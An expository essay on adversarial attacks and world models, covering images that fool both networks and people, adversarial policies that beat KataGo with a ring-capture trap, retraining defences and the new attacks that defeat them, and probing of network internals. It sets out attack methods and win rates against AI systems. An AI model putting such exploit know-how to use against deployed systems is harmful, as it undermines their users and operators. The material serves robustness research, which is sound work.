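Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so researchers make adversarial pictures for networks and test whether those pictures also fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made pictures that fooled ten networks at once. They added a layer to the front of some networks to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

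The changes were four times the usual limit for attacks on networks, so they might simply have made the pictures harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also tested each perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping preserves its size and texture, but the perturbation no longer fits the picture and hardly affects networks. Each participant did the test with up to three pairs of classes, giving 91 results. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the fitted perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, the picture belonged to neither class. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

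Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two copies of the same picture, for example of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They said which copy looked more like a cat, or more like a truck. Both copies showed an omelette, so participants had no reason to prefer either based on the visible contents.

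Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they made the changes with adversarially trained networks. Participants chose the animal's class from nine options. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network barely affected their answers.

| Study | Viewing time | Size of the change | Effect on people |
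|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 milliseconds | 32/255 per value | More errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | 2/255 per value | 52% chose the copy the attack predicted (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | Straight-line distance of 30 | About 90% no longer named the original class; in targeted attacks, 60% named the attacker's class (chance 11%) |

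The distance of 30 in the last row is equivalent to changing every brightness value by about 20 steps out of 255. It is a little under a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to this result.

Veerabadran and colleagues also give an effect size for the brief-viewing test, from an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with fitted perturbations than with flipped ones. When they repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, participants made errors on 13.5% of the pictures with fitted perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that such large changes may work partly by hiding useful parts of the animal.

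### How much the human cases prove

A person can have a causal model and still be fooled by a picture. A participant who mistakes an altered picture of a cat for a dog still knows how cats and dogs behave, and that editing a photograph doesn't change the animal. If told that the picture showed a cat, the participant could reason about the cat perfectly well, so the fault is in perception. Similarly, in a familiar optical illusion, a person who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer.

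A critic can reply that people are fooled far less than networks, and that the argument needs only a weaker assumption. Perhaps a system with a causal model can make occasional mistakes at a glance, but cannot fail on nearly every picture after changes it would hardly notice. The human experiments don't contradict this. With changes of 2 steps, participants followed the attack only 2 percentage points more often than chance, while a network not used to make the pictures followed it on 85.3% of trials, 35 points above chance. When participants classified one altered picture at a time, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

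Some of the apparent agreement between people and networks may also come from the design of the experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Participants often seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for these factors. The later experiment with paired copies avoids part of this problem, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, but the effect was small.

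The large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, but it isn't clear that the participants were wrong. They made errors if the correct answer is the animal that was photographed, but if the correct answer is what people see in the picture, its class may have changed, because changes made using an adversarially trained network tend to add features that people recognise. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using altered pictures that people could classify correctly when they had enough time.

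However, all these attacks were indirect. Replacing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one raised the effect on people from almost nothing to about 90%, so a network closer to human vision might reveal further weaknesses. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with unlimited time are truly more robust or whether attacks made for networks don't transfer to them. The experiments show that people with causal models can be fooled, but not that they can be fooled as badly as an ordinary image classifier.

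### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In the game of Go, it is clear what a system can see. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that the opponent cannot capture is alive.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. It also searches ahead by trying out sequences of moves, with the amount of search measured in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the version they studied was already better than any human player with 128 visits per move.

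Another program, the adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
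| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A single move at 10 million visits takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary plays poorly. A research team member who was a novice at Go beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server.

The adversary wins by setting a trap with a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

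People can use the trap too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong program based on KataGo. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would normally be almost certain to win.

### A flawed idea of which groups are safe

Misread pixels cannot explain these losses, because KataGo receives the exact position of every stone. Its search applies the actual rules of Go, so it has a perfect model of how each move changes the board. With unlimited search, it could find the best move in every position, yet it lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have a model of its environment and still fail because of errors in planning, and KataGo is an extreme case.

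The fault lies in how the network evaluates positions. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring of stones and broke the ring by changing one stone's colour or moving it by one point. They chose changes that did not affect the best next move, which groups were safe, or who was winning. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. Ordinary adversarial examples for images also use a small change that alters the network's output but not the correct answer.

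David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause in a forum comment in 2023. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines the information at each point with information from neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties. This works for a line of stones or a branching group. In a ring, a total can travel back to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with 4 liberties would seem to have 8 after two laps, and a group in danger would look safe.

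Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. He thought the network would need a more complicated method to handle rings, and that training would do little to produce one, because large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If Wu is right, the network has learned a substitute for the true concept of a living group. The substitute predicts safety very well in normal play, and the adversary wins by creating the rare positions where it fails.

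Later evidence counts against the part of this explanation about the network's design. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer, but it fell for the same kind of trap. They suspect that the usual training method is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions. That is compatible with Wu's claim that rings are rare.

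Whether this is a fault in the model or in planning depends on what we count as the model. If the model is only a rule for how each move changes the board, KataGo's model is perfect and its planning fails, so the Go attacks show that a perfect model does not protect a system from being fooled. If the model also includes learned judgements such as "this group is safe", then the model itself is wrong, and the attacks reveal a gap in only one part of what the network has learned.

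### What more search can fix

If planning is at fault, more search should help, and it does up to a point. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, each the last position from which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. The network's outputs determine which sequences the search explores, so a serious error in them can keep the search from reaching the right sequence for a very long time.

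Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black has a simple winning strategy. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black must connect them at once. Otherwise, Black can connect any two groups. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. They think this is because Black must follow the strategy for many moves without a mistake. For example, a player who replies correctly 99% of the time would get through 50 such exchanges without an error only about 61% of the time.

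Weak players can also resist an attack without understanding it. Partway through its training, the adversary was getting better at beating later versions of KataGo without search but worse at beating an early, weaker version. After looking at the games, the team's Go expert suggested that the early version was no better at recognizing the danger but played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save its stones.

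### Defences that stop only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings, 0.08% at first and a few tenths of a percent later. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own. One defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and the other was the vision transformer.

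| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Games started from ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | A larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many stones about to be captured | 512 | 81% |
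| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks are variations on the original ring. A person would find the differences small and the trap not much harder to avoid. The trained defenders seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring rather than the general fact that a ring can be captured. This is the best evidence that the network's concept of a living group is wrong rather than just poorly tested, because hundreds of thousands of extra examples would normally correct a small gap.

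One network from May 2023 had trained for 973 million steps since the change. If 0.08% of those steps used games that began with rings, about 780,000 steps did.

The two-stone attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and cannot make the expected recapture, because a rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. It makes this mistake even though the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

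The defences did make attacks require more computation. After nine rounds, for example, the attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computation. They suggest that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but they did not achieve this.

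### Directions through a city

A system can also be very reliable in ordinary use even if its model of the world is wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The transformer's directions were nearly always valid, but when the researchers forced it to make detours, it often failed to find a valid route to the destination. A map reconstructed from its directions included streets that do not exist.

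Each input was an exact list of turns, so noisy perception cannot be the cause. A detour is a legal turn onto a real street, and a driver with an accurate map could plan a new route from there. The fault is therefore most likely in the model's map or in how it tracks its position on that map. KataGo is almost the reverse case, since it has the exact rules but misjudges some positions. Both systems do very well under normal conditions and both can fail, so neither fact shows which of them has the accurate model.

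In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues' model predicted the orbits of planets well. When they adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. This suggests that it had learned shortcuts for predicting paths. But the adaptation could have failed to bring out knowledge that the model had, so the result is less direct evidence than an impossible street on a map.

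### Changing the board inside a network

If a system's behaviour is ambiguous, researchers can look for a world model inside it. The network in the Othello study mentioned earlier received only lists of moves. To find its representation of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it, so the researchers also altered the activity and checked that the network's predicted moves changed to match.

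Richens and colleagues point out several limits of probing. Researchers usually choose what the probe should detect and then train it to detect that, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe, or partly in both. The probe also recovers only the current state of the board, not what happens next.

The warning that intervention tests can be circular applies to anyone who simply assumes that the network will respond correctly to interventions. It has less force when researchers observe consistent behaviour. The Othello network could have ignored the altered board, and the test would then have failed. Circularity becomes a problem when researchers assume that the network would respond just as well to all the changes they haven't tried. A few successful edits support a claim about the edited parts of the board, but not about a complete causal model.

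Richens and colleagues also describe how to recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that does badly in the real world. They assume that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, not that it does nearly as well as possible in the real world. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. Because this requires assuming that the agent has a model, the method can describe a faulty model but cannot prove that one exists.

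Wang and colleagues have taken the first step towards an internal test of KataGo. When they changed a stone so that a ring was no longer complete, two or three channels in the network's 26th layer changed sharply across the whole board. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. Adversarial training changed the same channels in a similar way. These are only correlations, and the cause may lie in an earlier layer. A test like the one for Othello would set these channels to the values they have without a ring, then check whether KataGo correctly evaluates its stones as in danger.
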